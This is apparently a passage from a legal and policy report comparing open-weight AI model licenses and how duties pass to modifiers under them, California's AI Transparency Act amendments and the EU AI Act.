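Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under its *Modified MIT License* (2025), which adds one condition to the MIT text, and used similar terms for K2.5. Its newest model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has its own license, as does Ergo, the coding model Amazon released on December 1, 2026. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) calls Ergo's license more generous than its name suggests, though not open source.

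A model's family name is not enough to identify its license terms. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) notes that several vendors release a permissively licensed model and a restricted one in the same family on the same day.

| License | Derivatives and distilled models | Use limits on later users | Name or notice | Removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | No definition | None | Keep the copyright line and license | No rule |
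| Apache 2.0 | Works based on the original, except separable ones | None | Keep notices and mark changed files | No rule |
| OpenMDW 1.0 | No definition | None | Keep the license and notices of origin | No rule |
| Llama 4 | No definition, but a naming rule for models trained on outputs | Meta's use policy | "Built with Llama," and "Llama" at the start of a new model's name | Policy forbids doing so on purpose |
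| Gemma terms | Altered copies and distilled models | Modifier must write them into its own terms | Notice file, and mark changed files | Policy forbids getting around safety filters |
| OpenRAIL-M | Altered copies and distilled models | Modifier must write them into its own terms | Keep notices and mark changed files | No rule |
| NVIDIA, 2025 | Modifications and works based on the model, but not outputs | NVIDIA's ethics terms | Notice file, and "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" for Cosmos models | License ends unless the user adds a similar safeguard |
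| NVIDIA, 2026 | Same as Apache 2.0 | None | Keep notices | No rule |
| Kimi K2 | No definition | None | Large businesses must display "Kimi K2" | No rule |
| Ergo | Altered copies allowed, and no rule on training with outputs | Amazon's use policy | License with every copy, but no naming duty | Policy forbids doing so on purpose |

### What counts as a derivative

Apache 2.0 defines a derivative as a work based on the licensed work, with changes that amount to an original work of authorship. It excludes works that "remain separable from" the licensed work or merely link to its interfaces, and NVIDIA copied this definition in 2026. A system prompt, a filter or agent software is plainly separable. The hobbyist's adapter in case C seems to be separable too, since it is a separate file, but a copy of the model with the adapter merged in is not. Even the merged copy might fall outside the definition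 if the training involved too little human creativity, which is how the Shanghai court saw the Medusa adapter. Whether a work counts as a derivative makes little difference under Apache 2.0, though, because the license places few duties on derivatives.

OpenRAIL-M and the Gemma terms define derivatives much more broadly. Both cover any model made by transferring patterns from the original's weights or outputs so that the new model performs similarly, including by training on synthetic data from the original. A distilled model is therefore a derivative even though it contains none of the original's weights.

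That test depends partly on the developer's purpose. Suppose the clinic has Gemma 3 write 2,000 practice dialogues and then trains a different model on them. If the clinic wants the new model to respond as Gemma would, the new model is a derivative and the clinic must pass on Google's use limits. If it only wants examples of how distressed people write, the new model probably isn't a derivative, even though the training files could be identical.

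Other developers have taken different approaches to the use of a model's outputs to train other models. Meta's early Llama licenses banned using outputs to improve any other language model. Since Llama 3.1, in 2024, Meta has allowed it if the new model's name begins with "Llama." NVIDIA's 2025 license made clear that an output is not a derivative but left open whether a model trained on outputs is one. Amazon set no rule on outputs for Ergo.

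Even a purely technical change to a model can raise a licensing question. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines Central Kurdish speech models fine-tuned from F5-TTS, whose code is under the MIT license but whose weights are restricted to non-commercial use. A Kurdish developer may download the models and use them in research, but it is legally uncertain whether the developer may train one on another speaker, publish a fix for its faulty handling of numbers, or convert the weights to run on a phone. The study also describes software that is documented as running the models unmodified, although its code stores the weights at half precision. Most engineers would not call that a modification, but it might count as one under a literal reading of the license.

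None of these licenses clearly makes a wrapper a derivative. Integrators still have obligations, because many conditions apply to anyone who uses the model or puts it in a product. The words "Built with Llama" must appear with any product or service that contains a Llama model. Under the Gemma terms and OpenRAIL-M, offering a model as a hosted service counts as distribution, so the hosting company in case D would have to pass on the use limits even though it had not changed the weights.

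### Use limits and who has to pass them on

A RAIL is meant to keep its restrictions in force however many times a model is modified. The original developer lists the forbidden uses. Anyone who modifies the model may choose other terms for their version, but those terms must include the list as an enforceable provision, and the same applies to whoever modifies that version. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports a license conflict when a RAIL model has a descendant without a RAIL, because the required restrictions are missing. It also reports a conflict when a non-commercial model has a descendant that permits commercial use, or when a model that allowed no derivatives has a relicensed descendant.

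The lists of forbidden uses are broad and often vague. OpenRAIL-M, for example, forbids using a model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. If counseling counts as medical advice, a clinic that built a counseling chatbot on such a model might be in breach before the chatbot had said anything harmful. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) compared the clauses in popular RAILs with 25 standard ones. It found similar and sometimes nearly identical language in almost all of them, but people writing new versions had also added, removed and reworded clauses. A modifier who combines two RAIL models therefore cannot assume that the two lists match.

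Amazon's policy for Ergo is more specific. According to KIberblick, it requires anyone who uses the model for consequential decisions in medicine, credit, employment or law to provide human oversight, test the system and inform end users. Amazon does not intend the model for anyone under 18. It also says it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Conditions like these would be more useful to the clinic in case B than a ban on medical advice, because they describe how to build the product carefully.

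NVIDIA's 2025 license was less clear about later users. It required anyone using the model to follow NVIDIA's "Trustworthy AI" terms, but it let developers who modified the model offer their versions under different terms and did not expressly require them to include the "Trustworthy AI" terms. Even the first fine-tuned version could therefore be released without them.

Some developers publish a use policy alongside a license that doesn't restrict use. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a short usage policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that such policies conflict with open-source licenses, which often override them. A developer who wants binding limits should put them in the license.

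Other limits protect revenue and have little to do with safety. Under Llama 4's license, a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for permission. Companies that host Ergo need a separate contract with Amazon if they took in more than $20 million over twelve months. KIberblick explains that the threshold counts a company's entire revenue, including its affiliates', so a large corporation that sells access to Ergo as a sideline will easily exceed it. A business that only uses Ergo inside its own software, for example in a support chat, does not need the contract. Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* predicts that companies will be able to use K3 internally for free but will need a deal to sell it as a service.

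These commercial terms help a developer trace responsibility because the developer can identify any host that has to sign a contract. The contract could also require the host to keep the recommended filters running, though developers may not use it that way.

### Names and notices

Apache 2.0 requires modifiers to put prominent notices in the files they changed. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* takes this to mean that a company that fine-tunes an Apache model must document the fine-tuning and may not present the model as built from scratch. That reading is fair for a fine-tuned copy but works less well for an adapter, which is a new file that leaves the existing ones unchanged. When NVIDIA adapted the Apache text in 2026, it kept the duty to preserve existing notices but left out the duty to mark changed files. A modifier can therefore comply with NVIDIA's license without disclosing that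 the model differs from NVIDIA's original.

Branding clauses require more visible credit. Meta has such rules for Llama, and NVIDIA's 2025 license requires anyone who builds on a Cosmos model, or trains another model on its outputs, to put "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" on a website, in an interface or in the documentation. Kimi K2's extra condition, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, applies only to products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. These products must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2 on their user interface.

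Credit of this kind helps investigators find the base model, but it can also mislead. If the clinic in case A had fine-tuned Llama 4 and distributed the resulting chatbot or made it available to others, it would have had to give the chatbot a name that began with "Llama". Patients might reasonably assume that Meta had tested it, much as viewers assumed that Monty Python had approved ABC's cuts. Apache 2.0 and NVIDIA's licenses reduce this risk by allowing use of the developer's trademarks only to describe where the model came from.

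No license in the table requires a modifier to list the safeguards that it removed or failed to retest.

### When removing a safeguard ends the license

NVIDIA's 2025 license has the strictest rule. Anyone who bypasses, disables or reduces the effectiveness of a guardrail in the model automatically loses the license, unless they add a "substantially similar" guardrail suited to their use. The exception is sensible because a poison-control service, for example, needs a model that will discuss poisons, and it can replace a blanket refusal with its own checks.

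The clause does not mention intent. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, so the clinic in case A could lose its license without anyone at the clinic or NVIDIA noticing. The clinic could argue that a learned tendency to refuse is not a "guardrail," which the license defines with examples such as technical limitations, safety settings and security mechanisms. The hosting company in case D would have a weaker defense. If the developer supplied its output filter as part of the licensed model, the company disabled a guardrail without replacing it.

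In April 2026 NVIDIA removed the clause and made the license irrevocable, except for users who file certain copyright or patent lawsuits. Under the new license, a business no longer risks losing its rights to a model if it accidentally removes the safeguards during training, but NVIDIA also has no way to act under the license against someone who removes them deliberately.

The policies for Llama 4 and Ergo take a middle course by forbidding only intentional circumvention. Deliberately training a copy never to refuse would breach them, but the clinic's accident would not. Meta may terminate the license of anyone in breach, and California requires some developers to revoke a license when a licensee disables certain content labels. Ending a license makes further use unlawful but does not delete the file, so the developer then has to find the user and go to court.

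### What "as is" can and cannot do

MIT, Apache 2.0, OpenMDW, OpenRAIL-M and the Meta, Google and NVIDIA licenses all offer the model "as is" or without warranties, so the developer does not promise that it works, is safe or suits any purpose. A second clause limits liability, and someone who accepts the license generally cannot recover losses from the developer. If the clinic in case A had to shut down its chatbot and refund its patients, it would bear that cost itself. The developer's protection against claims from those who accept the license has limits. NVIDIA's license, for example, makes an exception where the law requires one, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

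This is a reasonable bargain between businesses. The developer gives away an expensive model, does not know what anyone will build with it, and could not afford to insure every product that contains it. The clinic knows its patients and can test the chatbot on realistic conversations.

The license does not bind the patient, because a contract binds the people who agree to it, and the patient neither agreed to the license nor received anything under it. NVIDIA's wording is consistent with this, since it excludes liability "to You," the person using the license. The MIT license more broadly excludes liability for "any claim," but even with that wording a developer cannot waive someone else's right to sue. Whether the patient has a good claim depends on product liability and negligence law.

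A developer can also require an indemnity, a promise by the user to cover what outsiders' claims cost the developer. Both NVIDIA texts and the Llama license require one for any claim related to the user's use or distribution of the model. Under Apache 2.0, a redistributor has to indemnify the original contributors only if it chose to offer its own customers a warranty or similar commitment and the claim results from that commitment.

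If a court ordered both NVIDIA and the clinic to compensate an injured patient, and NVIDIA paid $200,000, the indemnity would let NVIDIA demand that money from the clinic. It would not reduce the patient's award. If the clinic were bankrupt, NVIDIA would bear the loss, and it would probably recover little from a hobbyist like the one in case C. An indemnity can therefore leave a small modifier owing a sum it never expected, while giving the developer little protection against the modifiers least likely to have insurance.

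Where someone downloads a model can affect what they have promised. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* page offers a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai under the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, and lists the MIT license as "additional information." Someone who downloads the model there appears to promise NVIDIA an indemnity, whereas the MIT license alone requires none.

### Doubts about enforcement

Open-weight licenses assume that the developer has something to license, but copyright may not cover a model's weights. Copyright protects original works by human authors, and an optimization program sets the weights by adjusting billions of numbers to fit the training data. Engineers choose the data, the architecture and the settings, but they don't write the numbers themselves. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley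 argue that weights are therefore largely not copyrightable.

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that a user who violates the conditions of a free software license may be infringing copyright as well as breaking a contract. A hobbyist had released software for controlling model trains under a license that required credit and a description of any changes, and a company used the code without meeting those conditions. A copyright claim makes it easier for an owner to get a court order to stop the use. It also applies to people who never agreed to the license, because anyone who copies a protected work needs permission.

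Without copyright, a developer has to rely mainly on contract. The license for one model, *Micro-World [Open RAIL-MSD]*, treats anyone who accesses, downloads or uses the model as having agreed to its terms. A court might accept that for a user who clicked a button beside the text. It would be less likely to accept it for a user who got a merged copy from a friend under another name and never saw the license. Henderson and Lemley add that federal copyright law may override some of these contract claims. They also report that, when they wrote, developers had suspended some accounts but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms.

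Their argument is strong for ordinary weights, though it may not cover everything in a release. Copyright can protect documentation and code in the usual way, and a developer may have trade secrets or patents. OpenMDW deals with the uncertainty by granting permission under whatever copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights exist. That works for a license that only gives permission, but one that imposes restrictions needs at least one of those rights, or a contract, to be enforceable.

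Breaches are also hard to detect. On December 2, 2026, the day after Ergo's release, KIberblick reported that versions with the safeguards deliberately bypassed were circulating on Hugging Face, where Amazon had published the original. Public copies like these are easy to find, but a company that runs a modified model on its own servers can hide the breach from outsiders.

The people making these copies may not think much about licenses. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026), in *Policy or Community?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who make image-generating models and share them online. Their sense of responsibility came mostly from community norms, and much less from formal policies. They were unsure how to divide responsibility between themselves and the makers of base models, and they lacked clear ways to verify that a model was safe. Many used tools for crediting sources to protect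 themselves and build a reputation. The group was small and made image models rather than chatbots, but their position is much like that of the hobbyist in case C.

Users of permissive licenses have the opposite worry, that the developer might change its mind. Apache 2.0 and NVIDIA's 2026 text both describe their copyright permission as perpetual and irrevocable. The MIT license uses neither word. American lawyers disagree about whether an owner can withdraw permission that was given for free and not described as permanent, but someone who had built a product in reliance on it would have a good argument that withdrawal was unfair. A developer can release its next model under stricter terms, as Moonshot did with K3, but this does not affect copies of the earlier model.

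NVIDIA's 2025 license gave users less security because it let NVIDIA update the agreement at any time to comply with legal and regulatory requirements. Users then had to accept the new version or stop using the model and everything they had made from it.

### How restrictions disappear downstream

Most models have permissive licenses, but a sizable minority carry restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined 500 leading models and classed 61.4 percent as permissively licensed, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Another 17.8 percent had custom licenses with use policies, and 3.4 percent were Gemma models with a separate policy. The permissive group includes ten models under NVIDIA's open license. If any of them used the 2025 text of that license, calling them permissive was too generous because of the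 safeguard clause. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* found RAILs on 12.1 percent of models on Hugging Face in 2025 and open-source licenses on 61.5 percent.

License restrictions often disappear when someone modifies a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family relationships among about two million models on Hugging Face and recorded each case in which a descendant listed a different license from its parent. The changes ran mostly in one direction, from commercial and restrictive licenses toward permissive ones and toward copyleft licenses, which require derivatives to keep the same terms. The 20 most common licenses could be put in a single order, from those models tended to start with to those they tended to move to, that matched 84 percent of all the changes. Seven of the first eight licenses in that order were Gemma, Llama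 and OpenRAIL licenses.

This is the reverse of what the restrictive licenses require. A modifier may add restrictions to an MIT model, but may not drop the use limits from a Gemma 3 or OpenRAIL model. Some of the changes are probably innocent, since a person uploading a fine-tune has to pick a license from a menu and may think only of their own contribution. Either way, the next user sees "Apache 2.0" on the page and no mention of forbidden uses.

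In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licenses into finished software. They audited 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, and 140,000 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. In 35.5 percent of the steps from a model to an application, the application's permissive license left out restrictive clauses that applied to the model.

That number is good evidence that information about license terms gets lost, but it does not measure the share of developers who broke a license. An application may contain only its author's code and download the model separately when it runs. The author can put that code under the MIT license, and the model keeps its own terms. Someone who checks only the application's license will not learn about the model's terms, even though nobody has done anything unlawful.

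Jewitt and colleagues also built a prototype that encodes almost 200 license clauses and checks whether they conflict. It could resolve 86.4 percent of the license conflicts they found in applications. Hugging Face could run a similar check at upload and warn a modifier whose chosen license drops a restriction from the parent model. This would catch careless mistakes, but it would miss a modifier who names the wrong parent or none at all, and it would not show whether anyone obeys the listed restrictions.

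### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without crediting Kimi K2.5, the base model it had trained extensively to make it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that, according to Cursor vice president Lee Robinson, the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing power used to make the final product, and Cursor's own training accounted for the rest.

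Moonshot's license seemed to cover Cursor's use of Kimi. It requires products above a certain revenue to display Kimi's name, and the blog WhyOps puts Cursor's revenue at about eight times that level. The amount of training Cursor added makes no difference, because the clause covers derivative works and has no exception for modifiers who contribute most of the computing power.

Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on March 20, and said it was "proud" that Kimi K2.5 had provided the foundation. It added that the partnership it had authorized ran through Fireworks AI, which hosts models and trains them for customers. The statement did not mention the naming clause.

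Cursor's use of a third-party host makes it hard to judge whether it broke any rule. A developer can offer a customer different terms from its public license, so a private agreement could have waived the duty to display the model's name. If Fireworks kept the weights on its own machines, Cursor may never have needed the public license. Outsiders who compared Cursor's revenue with the license's published threshold may therefore have been applying terms that did not govern the deal.

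The developer holds the rights under a naming clause, so it can enforce the clause, sell an exemption or ignore a breach. Cursor's customers had their own reasons to want the base model named, such as deciding whether to trust a product based on a Chinese model, but they had no say in those decisions. By May the base model was public knowledge, and Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) identified it as the foundation of Composer 2.5 on the day that version came out. If the public needs to know which model a product is built on, a law that the developer cannot waive should require disclosure.

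## California's duty to act when a licensee disables content labels

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires developers to put a hidden, machine-readable label in AI-generated pictures, video and sound. Developers cannot waive the law, but it does not require anyone to name a base model. Until September 2026, a developer had to revoke the license if a licensee changed the system so that the label disappeared. The developer can now send the licensee a notice instead, a change that followed a dispute over whether revocation was compatible with open licenses.

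### The label and how it gets lost

The label contains the name of the company behind the system, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. A developer can attach this information to the file as metadata or hide it in the content as an invisible watermark. The developer must also give the public a free tool for checking whether a file came from its system.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of the bill that later amended the law, notes that screenshots, file compression and image editors can strip a watermark. People can also fake a watermark by passing a real photograph through an AI system that returns it unchanged except for the mark. These examples involve tampering with a single picture, whereas the licensing rules address a bigger loss, in which a licensee alters the system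 itself and none of its pictures carry a label.

The labeling duty does not cover text, so it does not apply to the four counseling chatbots. If the clinic in case A gave its chatbot a synthetic voice, the audio would need a label.

### The dispute over revocation

The original law, SB 942, applied only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. A developer that licensed such a system had to require by contract that the licensee keep the system's ability to add labels. If the developer learned that a licensee had removed that ability, it had 96 hours to revoke the license, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed the law's start to August 2, 2026.

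Meanwhile, the legislature was rewriting the licensing rule in a new bill, SB 1000. CalMatters (2026), a news organization that tracks California bills, publishes the enacted text and the earlier drafts.

| Version | What the developer had to do when licensing | What it had to do on learning of a noncompliant change |
|---|---|---|
| SB 942, 2024 | Require the licensee to keep the labeling ability | Revoke within 96 hours |
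| SB 1000, February 2026 | Require the licensee to ensure that the system includes the label data | Revoke within 48 hours |
| SB 1000, June 2026 | Require compliance and reserve a right to terminate | Terminate within 72 hours |
| SB 1000, enacted September 2026 | Notify the licensee of its legal duties | Terminate or send a notice within 72 hours |

In late June, GitHub announced that it had joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. It objected that open source licenses are perpetual and irrevocable, which is why programmers can safely build on one another's work. A developer cannot promise never to withdraw permission and also obey a law that orders it to revoke that permission. GitHub also considered revocation unnecessary because the law already applied directly to people who modify and deploy AI systems. It preferred the approach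 of an EU code of practice, which by its account only requires developers of open models to notify downstream users of good documentation practices.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that promotes free software, accused the companies of misdescribing open licensing. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, published on July 3, Kühn (2026) argued for the group, first, that the widely used generative systems are not open source and that GitHub had not named one whose distribution the law would prevent. The Conservancy's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*, a template letter for supporters to send to the bill's sponsor, argues more narrowly that none of the companies releases an "end-to-end" generative system under an open source license.

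Asking for an example was fair, but this argument does not resolve the objection. A company can release only a model's weights under Apache 2.0 and keep everything else secret, and the permission it grants to use those weights is still irrevocable.

Kühn's second argument was that permissive licenses such as MIT let a distributor add its own terms, including the ones California wanted. That would work for a new release, but not for copies that people already hold under the plain license. Someone replying to the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) on social media also pointed out that open source licenses allow any modification, so a license that forbids removing the label would no longer be open source. The same person noted that a developer who revoked an ordinary open license under the 2024 law would be breaching that license, because the licensee had done nothing it prohibited.

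His third argument concerned the GNU General Public License (GPL), a copyleft license that ends automatically for anyone who violates it. The GPL also bars people from distributing the software if they cannot satisfy both the license and their other legal obligations. Kühn concluded that the GPL already addressed laws like California's. It does so by requiring distribution to stop, which would do little to reassure a company that wants to keep its model available.

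GitHub was therefore right about the conflict, at least for licenses that promise irrevocable permission, but its announcement overstated the problem. The June draft applied only when the developer knew that an identifiable licensee had made a noncompliant change. It expressly imposed no duty to monitor anyone, so developers would not have had to pursue strangers who had downloaded a file.

WITNESS (2026), an organization that helps people record and verify video evidence, sided with the Conservancy in a letter of August 17. It argued that once a licensee removes the labels, only termination can stop it from operating without them indefinitely. It also warned that if only some AI content is labeled, people will learn to distrust the labels. This second argument is a good reason to act against such licensees, but it doesn't require the developer to be the one who acts. TechNet, a technology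 industry group, had already complained that the bill made developers police licensees and asked the legislature to place duties directly on licensees instead.

### SB 1000 as enacted

On August 21 the Assembly amended the bill to add what its floor analysis called a "notice-and-cure" process. The Assembly then passed it 72 to 0, and it took effect when the governor signed it on September 30. Commentary written before August 21, including the WITNESS letter, describes a stricter rule than the one California enacted. The final text has five parts:

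1. A developer that licenses its system must tell the licensee, when it provides the license, what the Act requires of the licensee.
2. If the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours from discovery to do one of two things. It can terminate the licensee's authorization, or it can notify the licensee of the violation and of the possible report to the Attorney General.
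3. A licensee that receives this notice must either fix the system or stop using it and offering it to others, including any copies. Within 96 hours of receiving the notice, it must tell the developer which it did.
4. If the licensee sends no report, or reports that it did neither, the developer must report it to the Attorney General.
5. The developer has no duty to monitor or investigate what licensees do.

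The notice option removes most of the conflict with open licenses. A developer that used Apache 2.0 can leave the license in force and send a notice. The law then forbids the licensee to keep using the noncompliant system, and Apache 2.0 does not exempt the licensee from state law. This notice is more demanding than the documentation notices GitHub had proposed, since a licensee that ignores it may face action by the Attorney General.

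According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the third step gives the licensee 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. That interpretation is sensible, although the wording applies the deadline only to the report. The developer's own report to the Attorney General has no deadline.

The law also leaves a gap when a developer terminates the license. The June draft required a terminated licensee to stop using the system, but the enacted text requires this only of a licensee that has received a notice. The report to the Attorney General depends on the same notice. A developer can therefore terminate a license, tell no public authority, and leave the licensee running the unlabeled system. The developer could still sue under copyright or contract law, with the same difficulties as in enforcing any open-weight license. Developers who want the labels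 restored should send the notice, even if they also terminate the license.

Anyone who violates the Act is liable for $5,000 per violation, which only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue to collect. Each day that a developer violates the Act counts as a separate violation, but this rule does not mention licensees. The Act does not compensate people deceived by unlabeled fakes.

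### What the end of the threshold means for a fine-tune

SB 1000 also removed the million-user threshold. The Act's duties now fall on every "covered provider," meaning anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, justified the change by saying that adding labels costs little compared with developing a model. That argument applies much better to a company that trains a model from scratch than to a hobbyist who spends a weekend fine-tuning an existing one.

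The Act does not mention fine-tuning, and its exception for "minor modification" does not apply because it covers changes to content, such as cropping a picture, not changes to a model. Someone who publishes a complete fine-tuned image model has probably "produced" a system and would then have to provide the same labels as a large company. An adapter is a harder case because it cannot generate anything until a user loads it with a base model. The hobbyist in case C could argue that an adapter for an image model is only a component, and the Act is unclear on this.

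Two provisions lighten the burden. A small developer can direct users to someone else's compatible checking tool instead of building its own. But the link must be clearly accessible through the system's user interface, and a person who posts a file of weights may not have an interface. The labeling duty also applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible."

The feasibility limit matters a great deal for open-weight models. The label has to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but anyone who downloads a model can retrain it or delete the code that adds the label. If the limit did not apply to permanence, it might be impossible to release an open-weight image model lawfully. The better reading is that it does apply, because it introduces the whole list of requirements. A developer would then have to add the best label it reasonably can, and would not be in violation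 just because a determined user could remove it. A court could reject that reading, however, and a developer found in violation for 30 days could owe $150,000.

### Sites that host weights

From January 1, 2027, a site that offers a generative system's source code or weights for download may not knowingly make available a system that does not place the required labels. AB 853 created this rule in 2025, when the labeling duty covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 did not change the rule but greatly increased the number of systems it can cover. The rule has no size threshold for hosts either, so it could apply to a university's download page as well as to Hugging Face.

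A host's liability depends mostly on the word "knowingly," which the Act does not define. A host that has never tested an obscure fine-tune presumably does not know that its labels are missing, but one that has received a specific, credible complaint probably does. The clause that frees developers from monitoring their licensees does not mention hosts, and a court might not excuse a host that deliberately avoided finding out. The safest course is probably to take complaints and promptly remove the offending files, which protected the platform in the Shanghai adapter case. A more cautious host might block whole categories of models or turn away Californians, which would hurt small modifiers most.

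The rule is also hard to apply to the way developers distribute models. A model's weights may produce unlabeled images, with separate software adding the labels. If the "system" is only the weights, a host could violate the rule by offering the original developer's unmodified file. If the system includes the labeling software, offering the same file is lawful as long as the software comes with it. The second reading makes more sense, but it leaves unclear what happens when someone uploads the weights alone.

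### One label removed in two ways

Suppose a developer releases an image model in two editions. The developer trained the first to hide a pattern in every picture as a label, so the label comes from the weights. In the second, the weights produce unlabeled pictures, and a small program in the same download adds the pattern afterwards. A furniture store retrains the first edition on photographs of its sofas, and the pattern fades until no tool can detect it. A poster shop deletes the line of code that runs the labeling program in the second edition. Both businesses then offer their image generators to the public online.

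Under the reasoning in the film cases, the store has made a new version, while the poster shop has only switched off a filter. Under the enacted law, both have modified a licensed system so that it no longer complies, and the developer has the same 72 hours to act once it knows. Each is probably also a covered provider, which would make it responsible for the missing labels even if the developer never finds out. The 2024 wording was less clear because it applied when a system was "no longer capable" of adding the label. The poster shop could have argued that its system was still capable because the unused program was still in a folder.

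Motive doesn't matter under the law at this stage, so the same rule applies to the store, which may not have known that retraining would damage the label, and the shop, which removed it on purpose. This is harsh on the store, but the notice gives it a chance to fix an honest mistake. The store does not have to retrain the model within 96 hours, because the Act does not specify where the label must come from. It could add a separate labeling program similar to the one the shop deleted.

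If the developer supplies the labeling program as a separate download, a shop that never installs it has not modified anything, so the licensing rule may not apply. The shop would still have to provide labels as a covered provider because its generator is open to the public. A studio that used the same weights privately and published only the pictures might fall outside both rules.

Retraining can also cause a problem when the label survives. The hidden pattern would still give the name of the original developer and its version of the model, although the pictures now come from the store's altered copy. The store must provide a label with its own name and its system's details. The poster shop could correct this in a settings file, but the store would have to replace a pattern that its model has learned to draw.

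## When a modifier becomes the responsible provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider," the party that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Someone who modifies another company's work can become the provider, but the conditions differ for models and for systems built from them. When someone modifies a model, the European Commission looks mainly at how much computing power they used. Modifying a system can make someone its provider whether or not the change altered the model's weights.

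### Duties for models and duties for systems

The Act, too, treats a model as only one part of a system, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. The clinic in case A therefore has to consider two sets of rules, one for its fine-tuned model and one for its chatbot.

The model rules cover general-purpose models, which can competently perform many tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider must document how it built and tested the model, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than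 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk," and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

A developer can skip the documentation if it releases a model under a free and open-source license and the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The developer still needs the copyright policy and the data summary. According to the Commission, the exemption doesn't cover open-weight licenses that require extra permission above a certain number of users, such as Llama 4's. The developer must also publish the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system.

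A provider's duties depend on what its system is for. A chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Since 2 December 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Unlike California's labeling duty, this one covers text.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the Act's other duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, including education, employment and justice. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's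 requirements.

### Taking over someone else's high-risk system

Article 25 of the Act lists three ways another party becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Suppose a software company sells a system that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use.

A recruitment agency becomes the provider of the software company's system if it puts its own name or trademark on it, even if it changes nothing else. Hacker and Holweg explain that the agency lends the system its reputation and so takes on the duties. The agency and the software company can still agree by contract to divide the work differently.

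The agency also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the system and the result is still high-risk. In Hacker and Holweg's summary, a modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not cover it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Retraining the system on the agency's past hires could qualify, and so could a new system prompt that tells it to prefer recent graduates. The software company can remain responsible for customers' fine-tuning by planning for it and covering it in the assessment.

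An employer becomes the provider if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot. In Hacker and Holweg's example, a personnel department uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few candidates. On their reading, the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results. This test differs greatly from the distinction between filters and edited copies, because the company has modified neither the weights nor the software.

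In all three situations, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must still help the new provider. The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* requires it to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing where relevant. The original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

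Many providers could come to use that exception. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on which systems are high-risk. Mayer Brown report that the draft treats a system as high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses. One sentence in the instructions excluding those uses could therefore keep a general chatbot out of the high-risk category and also free its provider from helping an employer who ignores the exclusion. It is fair to protect a provider from uses it has ruled out, but the employer is left with the full set of duties and may have no way to examine how the product works.

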